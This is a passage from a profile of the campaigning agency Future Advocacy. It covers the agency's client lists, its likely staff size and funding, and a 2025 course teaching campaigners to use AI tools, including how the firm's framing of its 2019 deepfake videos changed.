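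Future Advocacy's services have changed little since its early years, but its October 2025 advert gave more prominence to media coverage and social media and put research near the end of the list. In December 2024 the agency had listed its research clients in a separate paragraph. The 2025 advert dropped that paragraph and listed the Wellcome Trust and the World Wide Web Foundation among the campaign clients.

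Those clients are mostly charities and international bodies. Besides long-standing names such as the Jamie Oliver Group and the Elton John AIDS Foundation, the firm lists the men's health charity Movember, WaterAid, Islamic Relief and the World Food Programme. Its 2025 course page added ECPAT International and Terre des Hommes Netherlands, which work to protect children from sexual exploitation. The same page lists the Centre for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights. That listing is the likeliest sign of newer work on technology policy, but Future Advocacy doesn't describe what it did for the centre or when. All these lists mix current and former clients, so they don't show who is paying now.

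Motherbase lists about ten staff at Future Advocacy and online.pr lists between 11 and 50, but neither figure is dated, and the firm has not claimed its online.pr profile. The firm calls its team "small" in its adverts. It has three offices and at least four directors under Buston, so ten to twenty people is a reasonable guess.

On that guess, the Gates project is very large for the company. Twenty people at €120,000 each, the highest salary in its recent adverts, would cost €2.4 million a year before taxes and pensions, well below the Gates funding for 2025. Much of the money must therefore be going to outside agencies, partners and advertising, or being held for later years. The firm is also vulnerable if the funding stops. It made extending both the Berlin media job and the digital campaigns job conditional on funding, and if the foundation lost interest in German aid policy, the Berlin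 office would probably be the first to suffer.

### AI as a tool for campaigners

Future Advocacy still works on AI, but now treats it mainly as a tool for campaigners. On 16 May 2025 it ran a one-day course in Brussels, with early tickets at €499 and one free place for somebody who couldn't afford the price. The firm promised to teach participants to use AI to plan strategy, do research, adapt messages to different audiences, measure results, and make cheap videos, podcasts and images.

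The course also covered the older concerns of ethics and bias. Everyone who answered the firm's survey about its AI training said they would recommend it, but Future Advocacy didn't say how many people answered, and people who disliked a course are less likely to answer a survey about it. As of June 2026, the firm had no events on sale on its Ticket Tailor page.

In 2019 the firm presented the Johnson and Corbyn deepfakes as a warning. To sell the course, it described them as an example of using AI in its own campaigning. Both descriptions are accurate, but the later one suits a firm that teaches charities to make videos with AI.

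The same page refers readers to the firm's "lab" for more of its AI work. This is the Future Advocacy Lab, which is separate from the Gates-funded Lab in Germany. Future Advocacy wrote in 2025 that it had produced AI research "over the last 9 years", but the only datable work it named is from 2018 and 2019. Buston kept some interest in the subject, and in 2022 he sat on the data ethics advisory board of Profusion, a data consultancy. The firm's October 2025 advertisement for its Berlin media consultant listed experience of using AI tools ethically under "Nice to Have".
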